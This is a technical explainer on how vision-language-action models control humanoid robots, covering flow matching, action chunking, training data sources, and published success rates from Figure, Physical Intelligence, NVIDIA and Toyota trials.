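A VLA works on *tokens*, lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input. The robot's software cuts each camera image into squares and turns each square into a token, so a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel squares gives 256 tokens. The words of an instruction, such as "put the bin on the conveyor", and the robot's joint angles also become tokens.

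The vision-language model, which engineers call the *backbone*, then passes all these tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token with information from the others. A token that at first represented only a patch of grey plastic can come to represent the rim of the bin named in the instruction.

A smaller network, the *action expert*, takes in the backbone's internal numbers and produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future targets. In π0.7 it has 860 million parameters. The targets are either joint angles or hand positions, depending on a label in the input. If they are hand positions, a further calculation converts them into joint angles.

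The layer below carries out the chunk. The balance controllers described in the previous section need the requested poses slightly in advance, and a chunk can supply them. While the robot moves, the policy computes the next chunk from newer images.

To train the policy, Ai and colleagues adjust the network to maximise the average of

log π(aₜ … aₜ₊H | o, C)

Here *a* stands for the recorded actions, *H* for the chunk length, *o* for the recent images and joint readings, and *C* for the instruction and any other context. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded movement more probable in the recorded situation. The formula doesn't measure whether the bin reached the conveyor, so the policy learns to move it there only because the people who made the recordings did.

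### Tokens, regression and flow matching

A network can be designed to output a movement as numbers in several ways, and the choice matters most when there are two good ways to do the same task. Suppose a cup stands between the robot's hand and its target. In half of the recordings the hand passes 10 cm to the left of the cup, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. Let *A* be the sideways movement in centimetres, so that *A* is either −10 (left) or +10 (right).

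One option is to treat movements like words. RT-2, an early VLA that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divided the range of each number in an action into 256 steps and gave each step a token. This lets the network assign a probability of nearly 50% to each side of the cup and almost none to the middle, then pick a side. However, the steps limit precision. For an elbow with a range of 180 degrees, one step is 0.7 degrees, so a hand half a metre from the elbow moves in steps of about 6 mm.

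Speed is a bigger problem for a humanoid. One second of movement, at 50 actions per second for 29 joints, takes 1,450 numbers, and a network that outputs one token at a time must run once for each number. Even at 5 milliseconds per token, that would take over seven seconds. Better encodings shorten the sequence, such as FAST, which Physical Intelligence released in January 2025. The company says FAST made training five times faster.

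*Regression* trains the network to output all the numbers directly, without tokens, by reducing the difference between its output and the recorded action. With the usual squared error, if the recorded action is −10 half the time and +10 the other half, the best single answer is the average, zero, which sends the hand straight into the cup. Regression can still work well if operators always do the task the same way, or if the input shows which way the hand is already going. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of its first VLA, describes training with a standard regression loss. Figure argued that token schemes had succeeded mainly on robots with simple grippers and would be hard to extend to a whole upper body.

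*Flow matching* outputs continuous numbers and can still choose a side. During training, a program takes a recorded action *A*, draws a random number *ε*, and mixes them:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded action at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the tokens from the backbone, and must predict the direction from the noise to the action, A − ε. If A is 10, ε is 5 and τ is 0.25, the network receives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, and the correct output is 10 − 5 = 5.

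To generate a movement, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction *v* in steps of size δ:

A_τ+δ = A_τ + δ · v(A_τ, τ)

Since the network never receives A and ε separately, the best it can do is predict the average direction over all recordings that could have produced the mixture. For the cup, with noise that has a standard deviation of 10 cm, this average has an exact formula:

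v = (Â − A_τ)/(1 − τ), where Â = 10 · tanh( τA_τ / (10(1 − τ)²) )

Â is the average recorded movement, given the current mixture. Suppose the noise happens to be 5 cm to the right, and the robot takes four steps of 0.25:

| τ | Current value (cm) | Â (cm) | Direction v | Value after the step (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | −5.0 | 3.75 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.65 | −2.8 | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 5.44 | 4.8 | 4.25 |
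| 0.75 | 4.25 | 10.00 | 23.0 | 10.00 |

At first the value drifts towards the middle, because pure noise carries no information about which side to pass on. As τ grows, a value to the right of centre becomes much more likely to have come from a recording that passed on the right, and the last step lands on +10. Starting noise of −5 would have led to −10 in the same way. A real policy applies these steps to all 1,450 numbers of a chunk at once, so the whole path can go round the same side.

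Taking only a few steps makes the calculation faster but less exact. In this example, the noise starts within half a centimetre of zero about 4% of the time, and four steps then leave the hand less than 5 cm from the centre of the cup. Smaller steps reduce the problem, but each extra step requires another run of the action expert.

Flow matching also reproduces mistakes in the recordings. If the hand knocks the cup over in a fifth of them, a network that has learned them perfectly will knock it over about a fifth of the time. Ai and colleagues wanted to train on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations, so they labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the network receives the labels for a fast, high-quality movement without mistakes. Like the direction of the hand in the cup example,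 the labels let the network separate recordings that it would otherwise mix.

Some current designs combine action tokens with flow matching. In π0.7, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens, while the action expert, trained with flow matching, generates the movements. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, first trained its model for tabletop robots on action tokens and then switched to flow matching, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). Tokens give a large backbone a comparatively stable training signal, and flow matching lets the robot move without waiting for the model to generate hundreds of tokens.

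### Action chunks and delay

At 50 actions a second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second. If the robot carries out the entire chunk before it uses another image, the policy cannot react to anything that happens in that second. A person can walk 1.4 m in that time. A bin that slips from the hands at a height of one metre hits the floor after 0.45 seconds, and the empty arms may still continue to the conveyor and open over it. The faster layers keep the robot balanced during this time, but the hands keep moving to positions the policy computed from an old image.

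Robots therefore usually replace a chunk before it ends. If the policy needs 0.2 seconds to compute a chunk from an image, the first ten actions are out of date when the chunk arrives, so the robot starts at the eleventh. If the robot uses a new image every half second, it can take up to 0.7 seconds to begin responding to an event: 0.5 seconds until the next image and 0.2 seconds for the computation. The person walks about a metre in that time. Computing new chunks without a break cuts the longest delay to 0.4 seconds, during which the person walks just under 60 cm. The arm needs further time to slow down after the new movement begins.

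Frequent replanning can make the hand's target jump. The old chunk may be taking the hand round the right side of the cup when the new one, which started from different noise, takes it round the left. If the two paths are 16 cm apart at the switch, the target moves that distance in a fiftieth of a second, a speed of 8 m/s. Averaging the two plans would smooth out the jump but send the hand towards the cup, as regression did.

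In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published a method for this problem in *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models*. The method keeps the actions that the robot will carry out during the calculation and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. This removes the jerk but not the delay, because the robot still carries out the kept actions.

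The delay also depends on where the computer is. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models through a service that runs them in data centres, so a customer's images and the resulting actions have to cross a network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system with a large backbone in the cloud and a small action module on the robot. The system's reported delay from image to action was about a quarter of a second, and it reached 50 actions a second by sending them in chunks. Figure runs its policy entirely on the robot, which avoids the network connection.

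### Figure's Systems 1 and 2

Figure deals with delay by dividing the policy into a slow network and a fast one. In the first version of Helix, the slow network, System 2, was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that ran 7 to 9 times a second. Its inputs were an image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction. It compressed what mattered for the task into a single *latent vector*, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning in words. The fast network, System 1, had 80 million parameters. It used the latest vector and newer images to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

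If someone nudges the bin, System 1 can correct the hands without waiting for System 2. But it can't react to every change within a two-hundredth of a second, because a camera that takes 60 pictures a second provides a new image for only about every third output. The outputs in between can respond only to new joint readings. If the change affects the goal, for example if the bin turns out to be the wrong one, the robot also has to wait for a new latent vector.

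System 1 therefore always works with a goal that is slightly out of date. Figure built this delay into the training by giving System 2 older inputs than System 1, with the same gap as on the real robot. It also trained both networks together. The training signal from System 1's errors passed back through the latent vector and adjusted System 2, so System 2 learned to send vectors that helped System 1 move correctly.

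Helix 02, from January 2026, extends System 1 to the whole body. System 1 uses the head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint readings. It still outputs joint targets 200 times a second, but now for the legs as well as the arms and hands. System 0, the balance layer, tracks those targets. Figure says System 2 now sends a sequence of latent vectors for instructions such as "carry the bowls to the counter" and does not plan footsteps.

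Figure's newest version of Helix is Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's founder and chief executive, presented it in September as a test of whether a humanoid could start work in a home it had never seen. The main published change is that Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and trained it first on a large collection of human behaviour, whereas it had started Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. That article leaves open whether Helix 2.5 keeps the division between Systems 1 and 2.

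If Helix 2.5 performs as Figure reports, a humanoid policy doesn't have to start from a model trained on web images and text. But the published tests don't show that human behaviour is a better starting point than web data. Figure's controlled comparison was with a network that had no pretraining. A second comparison, with Helix 02, also changed the amount of robot data and where Figure collected it.

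### The π series, GR00T and Gemini Robotics

In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, the action expert uses the backbone's internal numbers, but its training signal never passes back into the backbone. This protects the backbone from the noisier flow-matching signal while the model learns to move the robot. Figure's joint training does nearly the opposite, letting the slow network adapt to the fast one at some risk to what the slow network learned before. The two companies use different robots, data and tests, so their results don't show which method works better.

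The models also differ in how a goal reaches the part that moves the robot. The earlier π0, π0.5 and π0.6 took only a short text. In π0.7, a second network with the same architecture breaks a task such as "clean the kitchen" into steps and passes on the current one, such as "open the fridge door". A third network can add pictures of how the scene should look when the step is complete. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of this input during training, so the policy also works when some are missing. Because the steps are in plain words rather than a latent vector, an engineer can see from the log, for example, that the robot was trying to open the wrong door.

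Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test that shows how much this breakdown into steps matters. The company asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It had collected no demonstrations of this task, though a search of its data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train the network that chooses the steps, and the robot could do the task without a coach. Nobody had to record new arm movements, so much of the difficulty must have been in deciding what to do next.

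NVIDIA's first humanoid policy, GR00T N1, was structured much like Helix. In the company's 2025 paper, a vision-language model ran 10 times a second, and a flow-matching module produced 120 actions a second in chunks of 16. In March 2026 NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, which replaces this design with one built around video prediction.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses two models. One plans the task, can look things up with outside tools, and passes one step at a time in ordinary language to the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA can write a short piece of reasoning before it moves the robot, such as "the sleeve is caught, so I should lift it first." This text may help with long tasks, and people can read it, but it takes time to write and may not match the calculation that produces the movement.

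| | Helix 02 (Figure) | π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | GR00T N2 (NVIDIA) | Gemini Robotics 1.5 (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2026; Helix 2.5 followed in September | April 2026 | March 2026, as a preview | September 2025 |
| Starting point | vision-language model; random numbers for Helix 2.5 | vision-language model (Gemma 3) | video model | Gemini, Google's general model |
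| How the goal reaches the action part | latent vectors | text, quality labels, optional pictures | instruction, with video and actions predicted together | text steps, optional written reasoning |
| Can a person read the intermediate goal? | no | yes | yes, as predicted video | yes |

### Policies that predict what will happen

A vision-language model learns mostly from still pictures and text, which contain little about how things move. A *world model* learns to predict what comes next, usually as video. Its training material includes footage of water pouring, drawers sliding and towels folding, and most of it needs no record of motor commands. Supporters expect that a network that can predict how a towel folds will need fewer robot recordings to learn to fold one.

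A world model generates images to guide π0.7, but the VLA still chooses the movements. The world model starts from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters. It takes in the current camera views and the next step in words, then generates an image of how the scene should look from each camera at the end of that step. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the hand should hold the handle, but an image from the wrist camera can show it. During training, the correct image is the last frame of the recorded step.

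DreamZero, the NVIDIA research model behind GR00T N2, builds its policy around video prediction. It generates the coming video and the matching actions together, so each predicted movement has to fit a predicted change in the scene. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well as leading VLAs. This is strong evidence for the approach, although it comes from the model's developers.

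DreamZero's drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. It has 14 billion parameters, almost three times as many as π0.7, and needed extensive optimisation to run at seven cycles a second on data-centre hardware. That is about the speed of System 2 in the first Helix, so a walking robot would still need faster control layers underneath. A picture generated for π0.7 can stay useful for a whole step of the task, so a slow world model is less of a problem there.

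A convincing generated video can also be physically wrong. A bin looks the same whether it weighs 2 kg or 20 kg, and no camera image shows how hard the fingers are pressing. A world model may generate a video of the bin on the conveyor even though the robot is too weak to lift it. Software could catch some errors by comparing the generated video with what the cameras later record, and stop the task if they differ too much, but only after the robot had begun to move.

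The boundary between the two families is becoming less clear. Ai and colleagues list earlier VLAs that start from video models, and others that learn to predict images as an additional training task. A developer can use video to teach a policy about motion, then skip the slow prediction when the robot runs.

### Where policies break

Instructions often leave out details that a colleague would ask about. With two conveyors in view, "put the bin on the conveyor" could correctly refer to either, and a policy that outputs only movements can't ask which one is meant. If the recordings don't favour either conveyor, flow matching selects one the same way it selected a side of the cup, and may select the other in the next chunk. When Figure asked its robot for "the desert item", the robot selected a toy cactus, as intended. But matching a request to the closest object could also lead a robot to pick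 up the wrong thing when nothing on the table fits. A planner that works in text could output a question instead, if its developers trained it to detect the ambiguity.

Objects hidden from the cameras cause a different kind of error, which more language training can't fix. A large bin carried at chest height may block the head camera's view of the floor in front of the robot's feet. Palm cameras and touch sensors help with an object inside the hand, such as the single pill that Helix 02 picks out of a medicine box, but they won't detect a person crouching behind the bin.

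Small errors can also build up. In most recordings, a skilled operator keeps the bin level and centred. If the robot grips it 2 cm off centre, the next image looks slightly different from those in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be slightly less accurate. Figure's dishwasher demonstration had 61 actions in a row. If one failed action spoiled the whole task, and each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would finish about 54% of its attempts. To finish 90% of them, it would need to succeed at each action about 99.8% of the time.

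This calculation leaves out recovery, where a good policy can gain most. During long tasks, Helix 2.5 sometimes backed away, changed its stance or walked round to the other side of a bed after a poor grasp or fold, according to 华尔街见闻. Figure attributes this behaviour to training on human behaviour. Longer chunks can also reduce the drift, since the policy makes one decision a second instead of 50, but they make the robot slower to detect that something has gone wrong.

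A policy that receives only the current image has no information about earlier events unless the scene shows it. A closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the robot has already searched it, so the robot may keep going back. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, and π0.7 uses part of it. An encoder compresses past images into a fixed number of tokens. This keeps the calculation fast, but a longer history leaves fewer tokens for each image. If 256 tokens cover 16 images, each image gets 16 tokens on average, and a detail such as a small label on a bin may well be lost.

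The network that chooses steps for π0.7 can also use a list of the instructions it has already given. Text takes up very little space, so the list can go back much further than the images. But the list doesn't record whether the robot succeeded, so "put the bin on the conveyor" stays on it even if the bin fell on the way.

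## Where the training data comes from and how often the robots succeed

A policy that learns by imitation picks up both skills and faults from recordings, so its developer needs many good ones. Language model developers can start with text from the web, which already provides examples of what the model has to output. A robot policy has to output joint targets, and the web has hardly any of those.

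Developers of humanoid robots have to make most of their training data themselves. Film of a person lifting a bin shows where the hands went, but it doesn't record joint angles, grip strength or when the arms took the weight, and the person's joints don't match the robot's anyway. The nearest thing to a shared library is Open X-Embodiment. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes it as a pool of over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, but few of those robots resemble a humanoid.

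### People at the controls

In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot remotely while it stores its camera images, joint readings and commands. These recordings contain exactly the inputs the policy will receive and the outputs it must produce. They are slow to make because every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Figure trained its first Helix on about 500 hours. The TRI LBM Team, a group at the Toyota Research Institute, used about 1,700 hours from its own collection and public sources. One robot recording six useful hours a day would need more than nine months to produce that much.

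People can collect training data without a robot by using a hand-held recorder. They do a chore while holding a gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached, and the device records the gripper's path and how far it opens. They can carry it from home to home. *RDT2* reports over 10,000 hours of data collected this way. The recorder doesn't capture the legs and torso, so a humanoid still has to learn some other way how to stand while it reaches. A path that was easy for a human arm may also be out of the robot's reach.

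### Film of people at work

Video is even cheaper to collect. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to record themselves doing chores and jobs. In four months, users in 108 countries uploaded over 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or about 94 cents per video. Uploads reached 30 minutes of video per second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index needs just under an hour to collect as many hours of data as the Toyota group's entire training set contains.

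Only some of the uploaded film becomes training data. Figure filters it for quality, checks users for fraud, discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones and rebalances the rest so that common chores don't dominate. Variety matters more than total hours, since a robot would learn little about other towels from a thousand hours of one person folding one towel. Figure counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places per 1,000 hours.

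Turning film of people into robot movement is harder. Developers can estimate hand positions from the images, or train the network to predict what will happen next and add the robot's own actions later. Physical Intelligence found that how well a policy learns from human film depends on its earlier robot training. Without that training, the network represented human and robot recordings completely separately. As the training became more varied, the representations began to overlap, and performance in new situations rose with the overlap. This suggests that human film can supplement robot data but not replace it.

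Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned one skill, walking to a place named in an instruction, from human video alone. The network only had to output how fast to move and turn, which can describe a person's walking as well as a robot's. Handling objects is harder to transfer. NVIDIA tested its GR00T N1.5 model on a humanoid with ten objects absent from the model's pretraining. Without further training, the robot picked and placed them in 15% of attempts, up from 0% with the previous version.

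### Simulation and the robot's own practice

The balance controllers described earlier learned from the equivalent of many decades of simulated movement. Skills for moving around transfer from simulation more reliably than skills for handling objects, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). A simulator can calculate a foot's contact with a hard floor fairly well, but a towel that folds in countless ways or a fingertip that deforms as it grips is harder to simulate. Handling objects also requires more precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off course while it crosses a room but not while it reaches for a glass.

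A physical robot can also learn from its own attempts at a task. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described training π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model, this way. Training began with demonstrations because the robot needed some successes to learn from. The robot then tried the task many times. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over by teleoperation to show it how to recover from a mistake.

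A second network learned from these marks to estimate how much longer the robot needed to finish. Suppose the estimate drops from 40 seconds to 30 over two seconds. Average work would have brought it down to 38, so the movement was 8 seconds better than expected. If the estimate had risen to 45, the movement would have been 7 seconds worse. During training, each movement was labeled "better" or "worse" based on this difference, and a working robot always receives the "better" label.

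Physical Intelligence reported that training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled tasks completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved failures. The gain makes sense because those attempts contain many small errors that are rare in skilled operators' recordings. Practice takes robot time, breaks objects and requires paying someone to reset the scene and judge the result.

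| Source | Cost of one more hour | Quantity in the examples above | What the data lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | an operator and a robot for an hour | 500 to 1,700 hours | variety of places and objects |
| Hand-held recorder | a person for an hour | over 10,000 hours | legs, torso and the limits of the robot's arm |
| Human film | a small payment, plus processing | about 43,000 hours uploaded per day | joint angles, forces and touch |
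| Simulation | computing time | about 160 years for one balance controller | realistic cloth, friction and contact |
| Practice on the robot | robot time, resets and damage | as much as the robots can work | anything the robot can't yet attempt |

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's Helix 2.5 is the largest published test of whether training on video of people helps a humanoid robot. The company *pretrained* a network on Index, which means it trained the network broadly before teaching it any particular job. It then trained three policies from that network, one each for picking up toys, folding towels and making a bed. On 17 September 2026, Figure published results from 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

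Figure called the test "zero-shot". *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), 박정환's detailed account on a Korean developers' forum, explains that this meant the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. Figure checked the toys, towels and bedding against its task recordings with an AI model and then by hand. The robots had already learned all three chores from recordings made elsewhere, and each of the three policies could do only one chore.

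Before each trial, staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without a fixed pattern. A towel that the robot folded but didn't put in the basket counted as a failure, and so did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

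For comparison, Figure trained the same network on the same task recordings without Index. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts, assuming that each trial has 14 toys, the bed has four parts (two pillows and two sides of the duvet), and every item is an independent attempt.

| Chore | Complete successes without Index | Complete successes with Index | Implied success per item, without and with |
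|---|---|---|---|
| Put 13–15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% and 94% |
| Fold four towels into a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% and 89% |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% and 91% |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although its own counts come to 8.3%.

Even without Index, the robot would have put away about four toys in five, but a trial with 14 toys almost always included a mistake. With Index, failures per toy fell by about two thirds. That is a large improvement, but all-or-nothing scoring makes it look even larger, as a rise from 8% to 56%.

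Chance also affects the result. For a success rate p over n independent trials, a simple 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

With p = 0.564 and n = 420, this gives an interval of about 52% to 61%. But trials in the same home may not be independent, because a narrow bedroom or a dim lamp can cause several to fail. With an average of 14 trials per home and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 13ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 3.6 and the interval widens to about 47% to 65%. This added uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the two policies.

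极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry think Figure's system doesn't really generalise at all. The counts for these three chores make that hard to defend. A stronger objection is that three chores in one region are a small sample of housework, and that Figure chose the chores, supplied the objects and scored its own robot. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but each also had its own robot recordings, so the test doesn't show how Helix 2.5 would handle a chore it had seen only in Index.

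To measure how the benefit grows with more video, Figure also pretrained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest amount eight times the smallest, and kept everything else the same. 华尔街见闻 reports that each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action by a predictable amount. The largest model's error was very close to the value extrapolated from the smaller ones. This is good evidence that more video will improve predictions, but Figure didn't measure completed chores in this test, and a policy that predicts the usual movement slightly better can still fail whenever a towel slips.

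### Toyota's blind trials

Companies usually test their own robots, and the person who scores a trial often knows which policy is running. The TRI LBM Team tried to remove this source of bias in a study of two-armed robots at tables. Much like Figure, the team asked whether training on hundreds of tasks helps a robot with one particular task more than training on that task alone.

The study covered 1,800 real trials, normally 50 for each policy on each task under each condition. The trials ran in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching. Before each trial, they lined up the objects with a semi-transparent photograph of the intended starting scene, so each policy faced almost the same arrangement. Other staff re-scored about 27% of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

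With 50 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the simple 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either side, so a policy that scores 60% may be no better than one that scores 50%. The team therefore ran a statistical test on each pair of policies and used a stricter threshold when it compared several at once.

Across all tasks combined, policies trained broadly and then *fine-tuned*, or briefly trained further on the task in question, beat policies trained on that task alone. Results on individual tasks were more mixed. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on two of three familiar tasks and indistinguishable from the single-task policy on the third. Its success rate was clearly higher on only two of five long new tasks, such as coring an apple or fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, but it got measurably further through four of the five. For laying a breakfast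 table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them.

Without fine-tuning, the broadly trained policy was on average no better than the single-task one, and on some real tasks it was worse. After the trials, the team found an error in its scaling of the training data, which may have contributed to these results. In one simulated task, the robot didn't move in 89 of 200 attempts with the fine-tuned policy.

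Both studies found that broad training helps, but in both the robots still needed recordings of the specific task. The Toyota results are more modest but came from a more careful procedure. The TRI LBM Team warns against reading much into absolute success rates, since evaluators can change them by making the task easier or harder. It aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. For Helix 2.5, likewise, the comparison with and without Index is more informative than the 56% success rate, which would presumably have been higher with fewer toys on the floor.

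### Long chores need recovery

If one failed step ruined the whole chore, a robot with a 99% success rate per step would finish a 61-step chore, like Figure's dishwasher demonstration, about 54% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish only about 4% of the time. But many errors don't ruin a chore. A toy that slips from the robot's hand, for example, usually lands where the robot can reach it.

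Suppose that each step works 95% of the time, and that after nine failures in ten the robot detects the problem and gets one more try. The success rate per step becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

and the 61-step chore now succeeds about 64% of the time. Allowing one retry takes the robot from 4% to 64% without making any first attempt more accurate. To get the same result without retries, the developer would have to cut errors per step from 5% to 0.7%.

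Recovering from an error takes time, and some errors, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a moment in the Helix 2.5 footage when the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and picked it up. In the same footage, folding four towels took over five minutes. Figure's limit of three minutes per towel gave the robot plenty of time to try again, more than it would have on a factory line.

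### Homes and workplaces

Adcock posted four hours of the Helix 2.5 footage, which is more than companies usually release. Estimating how often a robot succeeds also requires the number of attempts, the rules for success, and the number of times a person helped. Rivière and Denain gathered such figures where they could, many from the companies themselves. The table adds Helix 2.5 for comparison.

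| Robot and job | Where | Success | Speed or volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items and unloading boxes (arms and wheeled machines) | working warehouses | over 99%, from interviews with roboticists | close to a person's speed or faster |
| DYNA Robotics, folding towels | 10 commercial clients | 99% accepted | over 200,000 towels in three months |
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins | one 24-hour run | 99.4%, with no human intervention | over 850 napkins |
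| Figure, sorting parcels | one-hour uncut video | about 95% | about a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Physical Intelligence, folding clothes | company tests | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | five to ten times slower than a person |
| Figure, Helix 2.5 | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of complete chores | over five minutes for four towels |

These rows use different units, since a laundry counts single towels and Figure counted sets of four. When Figure's result is converted to single towels, Helix 2.5 failed on about 11%, compared with 1% rejected at DYNA's clients. Much of that difference comes from the setting. A commercial laundry processes the same few towels on the same table every day, while each of Figure's homes had a different surface and Figure varied towel size and thickness. The robots with the best results are also not humanoids. Rivière and Denain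 conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for industrial work.

Robots need a higher success rate in workplaces than in homes because they repeat the same job so often. A robot that moves a bin every 30 seconds makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate it fails about ten times per shift, and at 99.9% about once. Someone has to deal with each failure, so one person can look after many robots at 99.9% but only a few at 99%.

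Companies have published little data on how humanoids perform in factories. The robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for over 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. That comes to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, including any time spent waiting for the line. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars and that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since gone to the same plant. The number of cars depends mostly on how fast BMW builds them, so a count of interventions per shift would be more informative. Such a count would also be more informative than Digit's total of 100,000 bins moved at GXO, which doesn't include failed attempts.

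Such totals can include human help without showing it. Loki Robotics, which makes wheeled cleaning robots, acknowledged that many unusual situations in its eight-hour shifts required teleoperation, according to Rivière and Denain. Amazon's Vulcan picking arm also calls a person when it can't handle an item. Using human help can make commercial sense, but a success rate that includes it measures the robot and its helpers together.

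Speed matters more in parcel sorting than at home, where a slow robot can fold laundry while everyone is out. In *Scaling Helix*, Figure described its parcel sorting as approaching human speed, while Rivière and Denain judged the robot in the hour-long video to be about four times slower than an average worker. Robots can make up for some of this by working longer hours. Twenty hours a day at a third of human speed equals nearly seven hours of human work, but at a tenth of human speed it equals two.

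### Can film teach a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records none of their signals. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, even though she could see it. Brooks also said that engineers had good ways to record sound and pictures long before neural networks learned from them, but have nothing comparable for touch.

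Touch sensors on the robot solve part of this problem. By Unitree's count, its optional hand has about as many sensing points per fingertip as Brooks gives for a person. Figure's Helix 02 also uses touch, and The Decoder describes the robot unscrewing a bottle cap and pushing exactly 5 ml out of a syringe. These are demonstrations without success rates. The video used for training still contains no touch data, so the policy can learn to use its fingertips only from robot recordings, which are much scarcer.

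Pretraining on human behaviour clearly improved how Helix 2.5 handled toys, towels and bedding, which is a counterexample to the broadest version of Brooks's argument. But these objects don't need a precise grip, and the evidence on finer work is closer to what Brooks would predict. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot without force sensing using sight to turn a key in a lock, about five times slower than a person. According to Rivière and Denain, the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included the key.

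Pretraining on video might still help with fine work if a robot can learn to use touch later, through teleoperation or practice. Figure could test how much touch matters by running the syringe and bottle-cap tasks a few hundred times each with a policy that uses the fingertip sensors and one trained without them. If the success rates barely differed, touch would matter less than Brooks thinks, at least for those tasks.

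## Why the policy is developed separately from the body, and how well it moves to other bodies

Most robot recordings come from one particular body. A maker that replaces that body, or wants to sell its policy to other makers, needs to know how much of the training will carry over. The case for developing the policy as a separate product rests on four claims: a capable body does nothing useful on its own, engineers have to redo hand-written behaviour for each task, a learned model can improve without changes to the machine, and many robots can share the cost of training it.

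### Testing the four claims

The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, show how much a body depends on its software. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Several teams used the same robot, Boston Dynamics' Atlas, with their own software. One of these teams completed all eight tasks and two completed seven, while others completed three or fewer. Luck and the skill of the remote operators explain some of the spread. The dependence is also only partial, because a body without a policy can still do useful work if a person controls it.

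Honda's ASIMO, presented in 2000, is the usual example of hand-written behaviour. It could climb stairs, and later versions ran and poured drinks, but Honda's engineers had to program such skills one by one. Honda retired it in 2022 without ever selling it. In 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026), Sri Elaprolu of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that programmers once had to anticipate every situation, whereas a robot can now detect a table in its way and plan a route round it.

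Learned policies still need work for each task. Figure trained a separate policy for each of its three household chores, and Elaprolu expects developers to keep tuning models for each use, even when they start from the best general ones. The kind of work changes, though, because an operator can demonstrate how to fold a towel without being able to write equations for the towel.

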